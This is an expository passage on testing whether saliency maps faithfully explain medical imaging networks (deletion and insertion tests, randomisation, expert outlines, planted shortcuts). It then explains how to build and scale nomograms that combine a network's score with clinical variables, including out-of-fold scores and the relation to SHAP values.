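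The deletion test also favours maps that highlight one compact area. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues compared coarse and fine versions of their own method on brain MRI. The finer version was much better at pointing to tumours and about equal on insertion (0.847 and 0.845), but worse on deletion (0.510 against 0.453, where lower is better). They attribute this to the finer version deleting scattered patches, which damages an image less than deleting one large area. A team that reports only one of the two tests can end up choosing a method because of the shape of its maps.

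Some researchers avoid unnatural images by removing the top-ranked pixels from all the training images and retraining the network. Poolpol and colleagues mention an early benchmark of this kind in which several explainers did little better than random rankings. But the retrained network may use evidence that the original ignored, so the result is better evidence about the dataset than about the model a hospital will install.

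### Seven methods and four ways of hiding: the breast MRI study

The most thorough test of these choices on a medical transformer is the breast MRI study by Poolpol and colleagues. They used 1,022 samples, each a scan of one breast labelled as no lesion, benign lesion or malignant lesion, and split them by patient into 792 for training, 114 for validation and 116 for testing. Their network summarises each slice of the scan, then uses a second transformer to combine the slices. It did not perform very well, classifying 57% of the test samples correctly and finding 53% of the malignant ones, with an AUC of 0.81 for malignancy.

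Two of the seven methods, last-layer attention and attention rollout, give one map per scan. The other five (Grad-CAM, HiResCAM, gradient attention rollout, Grad-SAM and GMAR) use gradients and give a separate map for each diagnosis. The last three of these weight the attention tables by gradients. The researchers ran the deletion test on the five gradient-based methods with four ways of hiding a patch. They filled it with black, white or the darkest value in the image, or used attention masking, which removes the patch from the transformer's calculations.

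| Order of hiding | Black | White | Darkest value in the image | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| GMAR | 0.355 | 0.369 | 0.376 | 0.412 or 0.445 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

(The paper gives two figures for GMAR with attention masking. The lower one is the same as Grad-SAM's and may be a copying error.)

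With black squares, all five methods scored within 0.01 of random order, so a team that ran only this version would have concluded that none of the maps was better than random. With attention masking, the two best methods differed from random order by far more than the margins of error. The ranking of the methods changed less than the gaps between them, but Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout swapped places depending on how the patches were hidden. Over the first 30% of patches hidden, which a doctor would see in the brightest colours, gradient attention rollout scored 0.110 and Grad-CAM 0.117, a difference within the margin of error.

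Attention maps did worse, with 0.407 for last-layer attention and 0.413 for rollout, but the comparison is unfair because the test tracks confidence in only one diagnosis, such as "malignant". If one patch of a scan strongly suggests cancer and another strongly suggests a benign cyst, an attention map may correctly mark both as important. Hiding the cyst patch then raises confidence in "malignant", which worsens the map's score. A Grad-CAM map for "malignant" avoids this penalty because it leaves the cyst out.

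To compare like with like, the researchers turned each gradient method into a general map by averaging its maps over the three diagnoses and ignoring the signs of the gradients. These are the results with attention masking:

| Method | Deletion, one diagnosis | Deletion, averaged | Insertion, one diagnosis | Insertion, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer attention | | 0.407 | | 0.562 |
| Attention rollout | | 0.413 | | 0.565 |
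| Grad-CAM | 0.336 | 0.475 | 0.637 | 0.528 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.336 | 0.409 | 0.621 | 0.537 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.412 | 0.403 | 0.525 | 0.539 |
| HiResCAM | 0.417 | 0.421 | 0.583 | 0.568 |
| GMAR | 0.445 | 0.444 | 0.531 | 0.531 |
| Random order | 0.512 | 0.512 | 0.505 | 0.505 |

Grad-CAM lost its lead, with its averaged map doing worse than plain attention on both tests, and most of the other general maps were too close together to rank. Some of Grad-CAM's drop may be due to the averaging itself, which the researchers offer only as a simple device. Even so, much of the advantage of gradient methods seems to come from being applied to a specific diagnosis. That helps a doctor who wants to know why the network classified a particular breast as malignant. For showing which parts of the scan the network used at all, attention did as well as any other method.

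The study covers one task and one mediocre network. Poolpol and colleagues correctly reply that a map should match its model however good the model is, but they accept that the ranking might differ for a stronger network.

*Evaluating the Explainability of Vision Transformers in Medical Imaging* compared Grad-CAM with gradient attention rollout on four transformers, using 520 images of blood cells and 117 breast ultrasound images. It concludes that Grad-CAM was consistently better, but its tables show Grad-CAM ahead in six of eight comparisons on insertion, where higher scores are better, and only four of eight on deletion, where lower scores are better. For DINO, a transformer pretrained on unlabelled images, Grad-CAM did clearly better on blood cells (0.27 against 0.36 on deletion, 0.75 against 0.45 on insertion). For Swin, another transformer, it did worse on both measures (0.82 against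 0.60 on deletion, 0.52 against 0.56 on insertion). The tables include no random-order baseline, so it is hard to tell whether a map with a deletion score of 0.82 reflects the network at all. The best explainer for one transformer may be a poor choice for another, so a team has to run the test on its own model.

### Retrain and repeat

Two networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights often reach about the same accuracy. Arun and colleagues trained such a pair on chest X-rays and measured how similar their maps were, on a scale where 1 means identical. For collapsed lungs, XRAI, a relative of integrated gradients that scores whole regions, was the most repeatable method, at 0.643. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, was the least repeatable, at 0.176. Two networks trained directly to outline the collapsed lung produced outlines with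 a similarity of 0.976.

Low agreement between the maps may mean that the explainer is noisy or that the two networks use different parts of the X-ray, in which case faithful maps should differ. Running the deletion test on each network with both maps helps to distinguish these causes. If each network's confidence falls faster with its own map than with the other's, the networks probably do use different parts of the image.

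A map describes one particular set of model weights. If a software update moves the highlight from the top of the lung to the base, for the same patient and the same diagnosis, a doctor will reasonably ask which map was right. High agreement between maps doesn't prove that they are faithful to the model. XRAI was the most repeatable method on both of Arun and colleagues' datasets, but it failed their weight randomisation test on both.

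### Compare the map with expert outlines

The most common check compares a map with a radiologist's outline of the disease, which measures plausibility. Researchers usually score the match in two ways. The hit rate, or pointing game, is the share of images in which the map's brightest point lies inside the outline. The overlap score is the area shared by the map and the outline divided by the total area they cover. The two scores can disagree, as in one example from *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021), where a map for fluid around the lung had an overlap of only 0.078 but still counted as a hit.

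That study, by Saporta and colleagues, set the standard for chest X-rays. It tested seven explainers on ten findings. One group of radiologists drew the reference outlines, and a separate group drew outlines that served as a human benchmark. Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven, but its overlap with the reference outlines was about a quarter worse than the radiologists' and its hit rate was 29% worse. The gaps were largest for findings that were small, had complicated shapes or appeared in several places. The network detected tubes and other devices with an AUC of 0.969, but the brightest point on the map fell on the device in only 36% of cases. When the final version came out in 2022, Harvard Medical School titled its article about the study *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time*. *SHAMSUL* (2023) later tested four explainers on the same public outlines, known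 as CheXlocalize, and none gave a meaningful result for lung lesions.

Saporta and colleagues said they couldn't tell whether a miss came from the model or the map. In an earlier test, Arun and colleagues averaged all the outlines in their training data into a single mask and used it as the "map" for every patient. For pneumonia, this fixed mask matched the experts' boxes better than seven of the eight explainers did. For collapsed lungs, only XRAI was significantly better than the mask. Lungs are always in roughly the same place, so a map can score well without any information about the patient. Arun and colleagues advised training a network to outline the disease if a doctor mainly needs its location, which still seems right.

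Chung, Won and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Visual Explanations of Attention Maps for Transformer-based Medical Imaging*, extended the comparison to transformers. They trained the same design from four starting points on each of four datasets, and had medical experts draw boxes on 50 images per dataset. The third method in the table, named after Hila Chefer, passes relevance scores and gradients backward through all the layers. The table gives hit rates as ranges, from the lowest to the highest of the four networks.

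| Dataset | Grad-CAM | Last-layer attention | Chefer method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polyps in the colon | 38–76% | 36–96% | 54–98% |
| Breast tumours on MRI | 0–12% | 18–52% | 12–40% |
| Inflammation of the oesophagus | 52–88% | 82–98% | 72–92% |
| Bone X-rays | 30–78% | 40–94% | 34–94% |

Attention had a higher hit rate than Grad-CAM in 14 of the 16 comparisons, and the Chefer method usually had the best overlap. Chung and colleagues conclude that Grad-CAM is inadequate for transformers. On breast MRI, this is nearly the opposite of what Poolpol and colleagues found with the deletion test. The two studies used different networks and scans, and they measured different things. Chung and colleagues ranked maps by how well they overlapped the tumour, but a network may not rely on the tumour to make its prediction.

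Chung and colleagues' results for the oesophagus give a reason for caution, because the less accurate network's attention peaked inside the box more often. That network, trained from scratch, was right 69% of the time and hit the box in 98% of images. A network first trained on labelled photographs was right 85% of the time and hit the box in 88%. The boxes often covered a large area, which made hits easy, and they recommend detailed outlines instead.

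*Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, which introduced the design that Poolpol and colleagues used, also found that the transformer's attention maps did better than Grad-CAM maps from a three-dimensional convolutional network. A radiologist judged 150 Grad-CAM maps without knowing where they came from. Only 37 marked the right slice, and none pointed to the core of the lesion. The comparison changed both the network and the explainer, so it can't show which made the difference.

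Low resolution explains some misses. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues' brain MRI network ends in a grid of 8 by 8 cells, and the average pituitary tumour fills 0.9 of a cell. Grad-CAM's brightest point fell inside these tumours 1.3% of the time, compared with 46.9% for meningiomas, which fill about three cells. Low resolution may also partly explain why Akter and colleagues' maps missed most pituitary tumours. But gliomas fill about two and a half cells, and the brightest point fell inside them only 9.4% of the time. Gliomas grow into the surrounding brain and make it swell, so the network may have used signs outside the tumour's outline. If it did, a faithful map would count as a miss.

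In *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, Qiu (2026) made the fixed-mask comparison stricter by keeping the size of the box drawn from each map but moving it elsewhere, such as to the centre of the image. Grad-CAM and its predecessor beat the moved box on only two to four of seven findings in one public dataset, and on two of eight in CheXlocalize. Three radiologists beat the moved box on four to seven findings, so the test is difficult but possible to pass. For an enlarged heart, a box in a fixed position scored 100% at the loosest setting. Qiu's own method, which combines the network's map with a second map of unusual-looking areas, had better overlap at strict settings but was the least faithful of the three methods tested.

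*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) is the largest test so far of whether a plausible map means that the diagnosis is right. The researchers trained a convolutional network and a transformer on X-rays from one American hospital, then tested them there, at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi, with 303,768 decisions per network. Both networks' Grad-CAM maps passed the randomisation check, changing almost completely when the last layer was randomised. The maps' hit rates on the Stanford X-rays were 57.5% and 38.1%, against 88.8% for radiologists.

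Between 47% and 66% of the findings that the networks reported were false alarms, so the test had many errors to detect. The researchers scored each map by how strongly it concentrated on the chest, and checked whether the score separated correct findings from false ones. At the training hospital, the convolutional network's map score had an AUC of 0.484, no better than guessing, while the network's own confidence had an AUC of 0.646. Adding the map score to the confidence never raised the AUC by more than 0.011 at any site. In the Vietnamese X-rays, a combination fitted at the training hospital made error detection slightly worse, because findings with more concentrated maps were more often correct in those X-rays but slightly more often false at the training hospital.

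Chapagai and colleagues explain that a confident false alarm comes from something in the chest that resembles the disease, so its map highlights the chest too. They summarized each map with only one number and did not test radiologists, who might notice something that a single number doesn't capture. Still, their work gives a team good reason not to tell doctors that a sensible-looking map confirms the finding.

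### Plant a shortcut and look for it

None of the checks so far shows whether the maps would reveal that a network had learned the wrong thing. Accuracy on withheld cases doesn't show this either, because those cases often contain the same shortcuts as the training data, as *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes.

One answer is to build a faulty network on purpose. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, did this with X-rays of hands and knees and with photographs of dogs. For example, they added a hospital tag to the hand X-rays of all children before puberty, so that a network learning to estimate bone age could simply look for the tag. In other versions the clue was a striped pattern or a blurred background. They confirmed that a network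 had taken the bait by adding the clue to other images. If more than 85% of them switched to the wrong class, the network counted as faulty. Then they made three comparisons:

- **The faulty network on tagged images.** The map should highlight the tag. The gradient methods they tried, including integrated gradients, could reveal the tag and the stripes but were less effective with the blur.
- **The faulty network and a sound one on ordinary images.** This is the position of someone who doesn't know about the tag. The maps did not reliably differ, so there was nothing to raise suspicion.
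- **The sound network on tagged images.** The map should ignore the tag. Some maps highlighted it anyway, which would send a developer after a fault that didn't exist.

They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model themselves, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. With no hint about the clue, none of the explanations helped people spot the faulty networks. With a hint, heat maps still didn't help. The only evidence of a benefit was for visible clues, from a method that tests a concept the user names in advance.

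*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, more optimistically, that some explainers may reveal unknown shortcuts. It also compares the explanations of faulty and sound networks. A measurable difference between these explanations is useful to a researcher who has both networks, but a hospital has only one network and no sound copy to compare it with.

Real shortcuts are often harder to see than a tag. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) lists visible ones, such as chest drains, side markers and ink on the skin, along with the make of the scanner and signs of a patient's sex or race that radiologists cannot see. To look for the invisible kind, the same researchers had earlier compared a network's maps for diagnosing Alzheimer's disease with maps for predicting sex or race from the same scans. A close match suggests that the diagnosis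 relies on the same features.

Comparing many maps can also reveal a pattern that might look like noise in a single map. SpRAy sorts thousands of maps into groups, so a group that highlights the same corner stands out. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) extends this idea on four medical tasks. Its method finds outliers among the explanations or the network's internal features, then uses them to search for more affected images. Someone still has to decide whether a group reflects disease or an artefact, and *RoentMod* (2025) lists the expert time this takes among the main drawbacks of heat maps.

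Editing the X-ray and checking whether the output changes is a better test of a suspected shortcut than a map. *RoentMod* takes this approach, and Sourget and colleagues did something similar by masking the lungs. If painting out a side marker on 200 X-rays lowered the predicted probability of pneumonia by 0.3 on average, that would be far better evidence that the model relies on the marker than 200 maps that highlight the corner where it appears.

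### Checks to pass before a doctor sees the map

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* notes that researchers have no generally agreed way to evaluate explainers, so any minimum is a judgement. This one would have caught most of the faults described above:

1. **Freeze everything.** Fix the network, the explainer and its settings, and repeat the checks after any retraining.
2. **Randomise the weights.** Do it for the whole network and, if the map claims to explain one diagnosis, for the last layer alone. Drop the method if a patient's old and new maps are as alike as the maps of two different patients, or more so.
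3. **Run deletion and insertion** on withheld cases from the hospital that will use the map, with at least two ways of hiding a patch. The map should clearly beat random order on both tests, and it should beat the average map of all patients, or it adds nothing about this one. Compare maps for one diagnosis only with others of that kind.
4. **Retrain the network at least twice.** If the maps move while the diagnoses stay the same, say on the screen that the map describes this version of the model.
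5. **Score the map against outlines, finding by finding,** and against a box of the same size in the wrong place. Don't show maps for findings smaller than a cell of the network's grid.
6. **Plant a visible tag in a copy of the network** and confirm that the maps expose it, then confirm that a sound copy's maps leave the tag dark. Test suspected shortcuts in the real network by editing them out of the image.
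7. **Put maps for right and wrong predictions side by side.** If they look the same, tell doctors that a good-looking map is no evidence that the finding is correct.

The same checks apply to a network that reads patient records, with columns in place of patches. A developer can hide a laboratory value by replacing it with values from similar patients, and plant a shortcut by adding a meaningless column, such as a ward code, that matches the diagnosis.

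## Building a nomogram from the network's score and clinical variables

A nomogram uses the network's score as an input, so a team can build one without examining how the network produces that score. Most of the work is ordinary statistics. The main danger is that the network may already have learned the diagnoses of the patients whose data are used to build the nomogram.

The French engineer Philbert Maurice d'Ocagne invented nomograms for calculating with a ruler. *Statistical modelling for thoracic surgery using a nomogram based on logistic regression* describes the simplest kind, which has three parallel scales. A ruler laid across the known values on two of them crosses the third at the answer.

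Cancer doctors adopted nomograms because their usual tool, the TNM system, was too coarse. TNM, which dates from 1953, sorts patients into stages by how far the tumour has spread. Balachandran and colleagues point out that patients in the same stage can have very different outcomes, and that the stage doesn't account for facts such as how fast the tumour's cells divide, which a nomogram can include. In their example, a man with a 10 cm stomach tumour gets 54 points for its size, 81 for its rate of cell division and 0 for its site. His total of 135 corresponds to a 70% risk that the tumour returns within two years. They also list the nomograms that the cancer centre Memorial Sloan Kettering offers online. The oldest, for prostate and kidney cancer, date from 2001.

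Every line on that tumour chart stands for something a doctor can measure or name. A chart that includes a network's score has one line that doesn't. Suppose a network reads a scan and returns a probability of cancer, D. A hospital combines D with the patient's age, from 40 to 80, and a blood marker that is either positive (1) or negative (0), and arrives at this regression:

logit p = −5 + 4D + 0.05 × age + 1 × marker

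Here p is the combined probability of cancer. Turning this formula into a chart takes simple arithmetic, but the chart can be no more accurate than the formula's four numbers.

### Choose the clinical variables first

Balachandran and colleagues advise choosing the variables from clinical knowledge before the analysis. Many teams instead test a long list and keep the variables with a p-value below 0.05, meaning that chance alone would produce an association that strong less than 5% of the time. For example, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A combined model based on clinical, radiomics, and deep transfer learning features*, started with 18 clinical variables for telling endometrial cancer from benign thickening with polyps and kept four.

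This method can discard useful variables. *A retrospective study on predicting clinically significant prostate cancer* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combined an ultrasound score with clinical data on 162 men. PSA density (the blood level of the protein PSA divided by prostate volume) had a median of 0.35 in men with significant cancer and 0.18 in the others. But in the regression, PSA density had a p-value of 0.82 and total PSA had one of 0.74, so the nomogram included neither. The regression also contained both total PSA and prostate volume, which together determine PSA density. The high p-values probably reflect that overlap rather than a lack of information in PSA.

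Selection also distorts the coefficients of the variables it keeps. In a small sample, a variable often passes the test partly because its association happens to look stronger in these patients than it really is. Its coefficient is then too large, and the nomogram gives it too many points.

A clinical variable belongs on the nomogram if it adds information to the image score, but Liu and colleagues selected theirs in a regression that didn't include the score. The score also needs to add information to the clinical variables. *A plea for taking all available clinical information into account* warns that scores computed from thousands of molecular measurements are sometimes little more than stand-ins for clinical variables, and the same could happen with an image score if the scan reveals the patient's age. Keeping age in the regression whatever its p-value shows how much the score adds beyond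 age.

Some teams repeat the variable selection within each round of cross-validation, as *Multiphase dynamic contrast-enhanced magnetic resonance imaging radiomics nomogram* does. This reduces bias in the performance estimate but doesn't improve the choice of variables. If the selected variables change from round to round, much of the selection is probably due to chance.

The number of patients limits how many variables a team can use. Balachandran and colleagues give the usual rule of at least ten events per variable, so three predictors need at least 30 patients with the disease. The count should include every variable the team tried, not just the ones it kept. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction of gross extrathyroidal extension in papillary thyroid carcinoma*, had 37 patients whose thyroid cancer had visibly spread beyond the gland, but only 25 were in the training group.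 That is too few for the three predictors in their nomogram, let alone the 15 clinical and MRI variables they started with. They describe their study as preliminary.

### Use scores from patients outside the training set

A large network can partly memorise its training patients. Its scores for them are then close to 1 for those with the disease and close to 0 for those without, so it looks more reliable than it will be for other patients. In Xu and colleagues' study, the score that combined network features with measured image properties had an AUC of 0.992 in the training patients, 0.936 in other patients from the same hospital and 0.864 at a second hospital. A regression fitted to the training patients gives the score more weight than its performance in other patients justifies.

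Suppose this error doubles the coefficient of D in the worked example from 4 to 8, and the intercept shifts to −6.6 to keep the logit the same for the average patient, whose D is 0.40. A 64-year-old with a positive marker and a D of 0.10 should get a risk of 40%, but the faulty chart gives her 17%. With a D of 0.70, she should get 88%, but the chart gives 96%. Age and the marker also lose half their points relative to the score, so the chart understates their importance.

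Höfling and Tibshirani (2008), in *A study of pre-validation*, measured how large the error can be. They used the activity of 4,918 genes in 78 women with breast cancer to build a score that predicted a good or a poor outcome. Then they entered the score in a logistic regression with six clinical variables. When they used the same women for both steps, the score had a coefficient of 4.10, so a "poor" prediction multiplied the odds of a poor outcome by 60. When each woman's score came from a model fitted without her data, the coefficient was 1.54 and the odds rose less than fivefold. With a second scoring method, the coefficient fell from 5.62 to 0.72, which was no longer clearly different from zero.

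The correction also changed the clinical coefficients. With the first score, the coefficient for a high tumour grade went from −0.70 on the re-used patients to +0.56 after the correction. Both estimates are very uncertain, but a nomogram based on the uncorrected coefficient would have taken points away from women with more aggressive tumours.

The correction, which statisticians call pre-validation, produces what machine-learning researchers call out-of-fold scores. For 1,000 patients it works like this:

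1. Divide the patients at random into five groups of 200, keeping all the images of one patient in the same group.
2. Train the network on four of the groups and use it to score the fifth.
3. Repeat this until each group has had its turn, so that every patient has a score from a network trained without her.
4. Fit the logistic regression to all 1,000 patients, using these scores and the clinical variables.
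5. Train one last network on everybody, and use it with the regression's coefficients for new patients.

The last network is trained on more patients than the other five, so its scores may be slightly better than those used to fit the coefficients. This error is small and conservative compared with the one it replaces.

Höfling and Tibshirani recommend five or ten groups. In *Pre-validation Revisited*, Shang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025) prefer to leave out one patient at a time because this uses the data more efficiently. This is easy with the simple regressions they study, but a deep network would need 1,000 training runs for 1,000 patients.

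Every step that uses the diagnoses has to happen inside the cross-validation loop. In the breast cancer data, this meant choosing the 70 most informative genes again in each round. For a network, these steps include selecting image features and deciding when to stop training. *A radiomics–deep learning nomogram integrating intratumoral and peritumoral DCE-MRI features* describes a pipeline that selected its features on the full training set and cross-validated only the later steps, so the cross-validation couldn't detect overfitting in the feature selection.

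The usual significance test is still unreliable with out-of-fold scores. Höfling and Tibshirani repeated the procedure 100 times with different random groups, and the gene score was significant at the 0.05 level in 66 runs under the usual test, but in only 21 and 27 runs under two of their three corrected tests. Shang and colleagues offer further corrections, including one that repeats the whole procedure on resampled patients. A team that only wants a nomogram can ignore the score's p-value, since the coefficient is generally sound.

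The other remedy is to fit the regression on patients who were not used to train the network. This suits a hospital that buys a finished network, because none of its own patients were in the training data. De Bin, Herold and Boulesteix (2014), in *Added predictive value of omics data*, show the risk of reusing the training patients, using a gene score for survival in acute leukaemia that was developed on 163 patients. When they fitted the combined model to the same 163, it predicted survival in 79 new patients slightly less well than a model with the clinical variables alone, with an average error of 0.190 against 0.181. They recommend refitting the model on the new patients, although with only 33 deaths among them the coefficients would be imprecise.

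Measuring performance on out-of-fold predictions is not enough if the nomogram comes from a different fit. *A Pathological Image-Based Pathomics Signature Combined with Clinicopathological Features* reports its accuracy from out-of-fold predictions but takes the nomogram's coefficients from a single fit on all 416 patients. The stated reason is that a usable nomogram needs one model rather than ten. The image score does need a single model, but the regression could still have used the out-of-fold scores.

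### Enter the score as a probability or a logit

The example enters D as a probability, which is common in published nomograms and gives an evenly spaced scale, but loses information when D is near 0 or 1. For a 60-year-old with a negative marker, the formula gives a risk of 12.0% if D is 0.001 and 12.8% if D is 0.02. The chart therefore barely separates these scores, even if they reflect a real difference between risks of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 50.

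Using the logit of D avoids this. Without clinical variables, the regression would be

logit p = b + a × logit(D)

This is Platt scaling, a standard way to recalibrate a model, which *Finite-sample Calibration Guarantees for Binary Segmentation* (2026) sets out in this form. If the network is already well calibrated, the fitted values are near a = 1 and b = 0 and leave its scores almost unchanged. If the network is overconfident, a is below 1 and pulls extreme scores towards the middle. *Random Forest Calibration* (2025) notes that when the regression uses the probability instead, no choice of coefficients can return the original scores, so it distorts even perfect ones. Both regressions need to be fitted on patients outside the training data, as *From Uncertainty to Precision* (2024) specifies for recalibration in general.

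A D of exactly 0 or 1 has no finite logit, so a team can cap the scores at, say, 0.001 and 0.999. It can also use beta calibration, which *Classifier Calibration* (2021) describes as a regression on ln D and ln(1 − D). Beta calibration can adjust the two ends of the scale by different amounts and can still leave a well-calibrated score unchanged. Both terms depend only on D, so they fit on a single line of the nomogram.

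The logit seems the better default. A team that prefers the probability should check on held-out patients that it fits at least as well as the logit, especially at low risks if doctors will use the nomogram to rule out cancer.

### Turn the coefficients into points

The length of each variable's line on the chart depends on how far the variable can move the logit. This distance is the variable's coefficient multiplied by its range. D can move the logit by 4, age by 0.05 × 40 = 2 and the marker by 1. D has the longest line, which gets 100 points, so one logit unit is worth 25 points.

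| Predictor | Range | Largest effect on the logit | Points available | This patient | Her points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network score D | 0 to 1 | 4 | 100 | 0.70 | 70 |
| Age | 40 to 80 | 2 | 50 | 64 | 30 |
| Marker | negative or positive | 1 | 25 | positive | 25 |

A patient with no points is 40 years old, with a D of 0 and a negative marker. Her logit is −5 + 2 = −3, so for everyone

logit p = −3 + total points / 25

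The patient in the table has 125 points. Her logit is −3 + 5 = 2.0, which corresponds to a risk of 88%. If the network had given her scan a D of 0.10 instead, she would have 65 points, a logit of −0.4 and a risk of 40%.

The last line of the chart shows the risk for each point total. Its marks are unevenly spaced because the same number of points changes the risk more near 50% than near 0% or 100%. Going from 75 to 100 points raises the risk from 50% to 73%, while going from 150 to 175 raises it only from 95% to 98%. The lowest risk the chart can show is 4.7%.

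If a coefficient is negative, the scale runs backwards so that nobody has to subtract. In the thoracic surgery guide's example, younger patients are more likely to have cancer in certain lymph nodes, so age 90 gets 0 points and the points rise as age falls.

A common mistake is to give 100 points to the predictor with the largest coefficient and ignore the predictors' ranges. Xu and colleagues describe their scaling this way. It works if all the predictors have the same range, but not if their units differ. In their clinical regression, the hormone estradiol had an odds ratio of only 0.998 per unit, but its standard deviation was 372 units, and a difference of that size changes the logit by 0.74. That is nearly as much as the 0.81 change from abnormal bleeding, which had an odds ratio of 2.25.

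The points also depend on where each scale starts. If the hospital drew the age scale from 20 to 90, the same woman would get 55 points for her age instead of 30. Her total would be 150 and the logit for a patient with no points would be −4, but the woman's risk would still be 88%. So a reader can tell little about how much her age matters from the 30 points alone.

*Drawing Nomograms with R* shows how to use the free package rms to draw a nomogram from a fitted regression, with optional bars for the uncertainty of each score. The bars are useful because readers need to pay attention to the uncertainty around a single estimate, as Iasonos, Schrag and colleagues (2008) warn in *How to build and interpret a nomogram for cancer prognosis*.

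A web form can apply the formula directly, which avoids errors in reading the scales. It should reject ages outside 40 to 80, because the regression has no data there. It should also record which version of the network produced D. A retrained network may give the same scan a score of 0.55 instead of 0.70, and the old coefficient would then be wrong until the team refitted the regression.

### Curved effects and interactions

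The formula assumes that each year of age adds the same amount to the logit. If the risk climbs until 70 and then levels off, a straight line gives too many points to the oldest patients. The usual solution is a spline, a smooth curve made of joined pieces and fitted to the data. On the chart, the marks for age would be widely spaced up to 70 and crowded after that. Splitting patients into "under 60" and "60 and over" is simpler but worse, because it treats a 59-year-old the same as a 40-year-old but differently from a 61-year-old.

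Each bend in a curve adds a coefficient to estimate, so a sample with 30 or 40 cancers can probably support one curve at most. D is the best candidate because it contributes the most to the prediction.

An interaction means that the effect of one variable depends on another. Suppose the scan is more informative in patients with a positive marker, so that the coefficient of D is 5 for them and 4 for the others. The chart would then need two lines for D, one for each marker result, with the marker's own effect built in. The line would run from 0 to 4 logit units for patients with a negative marker and from 1 to 6 for those with a positive one. *Drawing Nomograms with R* gives a similar example, with separate lactate scales for men and women.

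Two lines are still readable, but an interaction between D and age would need a line for every age, or at least every decade. A web form could handle this, but the doctor would lose the overview that makes the chart attractive. It's better to leave the interaction out unless there is a medical reason to expect one, or far more data than most of these studies have.

### Points and SHAP values carry the same information

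*The Partial Response Network* (Lisboa, Ortega-Martorell and colleagues, 2019) describes a nomogram as a picture of what each input contributes to the logit. SHAP also divides a prediction into contributions, and for a regression like this one, the two sets of contributions differ only in their starting points and units.

The reason is that the terms simply add up. Replacing the average patient's age with this patient's age changes the logit by the same amount whatever the other inputs are, so the order in which SHAP adds the inputs makes no difference. Each share is the coefficient times the distance from the average:

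share = β × (value − average value)

The points are instead the distance from the low end of the scale, multiplied by 25. Suppose the background patients average 0.40 for D and 60 for age, and 30% of them have a positive marker. Their average logit is −5 + 1.6 + 3 + 0.3 = −0.1, which is where the SHAP chart starts.

| Predictor | SHAP share | Share × 25 | Points at the average value | Her points |
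|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network score D | 1.2 | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| Age | 0.2 | 5 | 25 | 30 |
| Marker | 0.7 | 17.5 | 7.5 | 25 |
| Total | 2.1 | 52.5 | 72.5 | 125 |

Starting from −0.1, the shares lead to the same logit of 2.0 as the nomogram.

The two displays can still rank the same variables differently. On the nomogram, this patient's age counts for more than her marker (30 points against 25). On the SHAP chart, it counts for much less (0.2 against 0.7), because her age, 64, is close to the average, while most patients, unlike her, have a negative marker. Both rankings are correct, but the nomogram compares her with a 40-year-old and SHAP compares her with the hospital's usual patients. The SHAP comparison is probably closer to what a doctor means when asking why this patient's risk is high.

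The match holds for the marginal version of SHAP, on the logit scale, in a regression without interactions. In that case, a nomogram and a SHAP chart of the same regression give the same explanation, and the SHAP bar for D gives no more insight into the scan than the nomogram's line for D.

### What the chart leaves unexplained

The network's score supplies 70 of the patient's 125 points, so for a patient like her the nomogram mostly presents the black box's output in a more readable form. It shows exactly how a D of 0.70 affects her risk, but not why the network returned 0.70 rather than 0.10, which would have put her risk at 40% instead of 88%.

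Papers sometimes fail to distinguish between the interpretability of a nomogram and that of the network score it includes. The breast cancer nomogram paper that selected its features before cross-validation justifies its choice of logistic regression partly by the method's "high interpretability", although one of the inputs is a deep-learning score. In Zeng and colleagues' thyroid study, a network returns a probability from the MRI scan, a second model combines that probability with 13 measured image features, and the second model's output becomes one line of the nomogram. The researchers appear to have fitted all three stages on the same 70 patients.

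Out-of-fold scores don't protect the nomogram from a shortcut either. If the network responds to a mark that one hospital puts on the scans of its sickest patients, the mark appears in every group, so the regression still gives D a large coefficient.

The chart lets a doctor see how much a patient's predicted risk depends on the network, the part nobody can inspect. The doctor can keep the patient's 55 points for age and marker and move D from 0 to 1, which raises the risk from 31% to 96%. If the hospital would do a biopsy at any risk above 20%, the scan's score can't change the decision, so the doctor doesn't need to decide whether to believe it. If the threshold is 50%, the decision depends on the score, and the doctor has good reason to look at the scan or ask for a second reading. A web form could show this range next to every result, which would probably be more useful than giving the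 risk to another decimal place.

When the inputs are tabular variables rather than pixels, a team may be able to remove the nomogram's opaque line for the network's score. Lisboa and colleagues start with a trained network and set every input to its median. They vary one input at a time and record how the logit changes, which gives a curve for each variable. Then they vary the inputs in pairs and subtract the single-variable effects, which leaves the interactions. Continuing to larger groups would reproduce the network exactly, but they stop at pairs, keep the curves that best predict the real outcomes and draw those as a nomogram.

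In *Translation of Black-Box Clinical Prediction Models into Standalone Transparent Nomograms*, Pigot, Lisboa and colleagues (2026) applied a version of this to the records of 50,356 heart transplant patients. They turned a network with 22 inputs into a chart with 20 single effects and 10 interactions, including one between kidney function and the patient's condition at the time of the transplant. The chart kept more than 90% of the network's advantage over guessing, though the network was only modestly accurate. Because it replaces the network, a doctor can dispute any line of the chart. Pigot and colleagues contrast this with a popular kind of "machine-learning nomogram", in which the team uses the trained model only to rank the variables, then fits a new regression that keeps nothing else the model learned.

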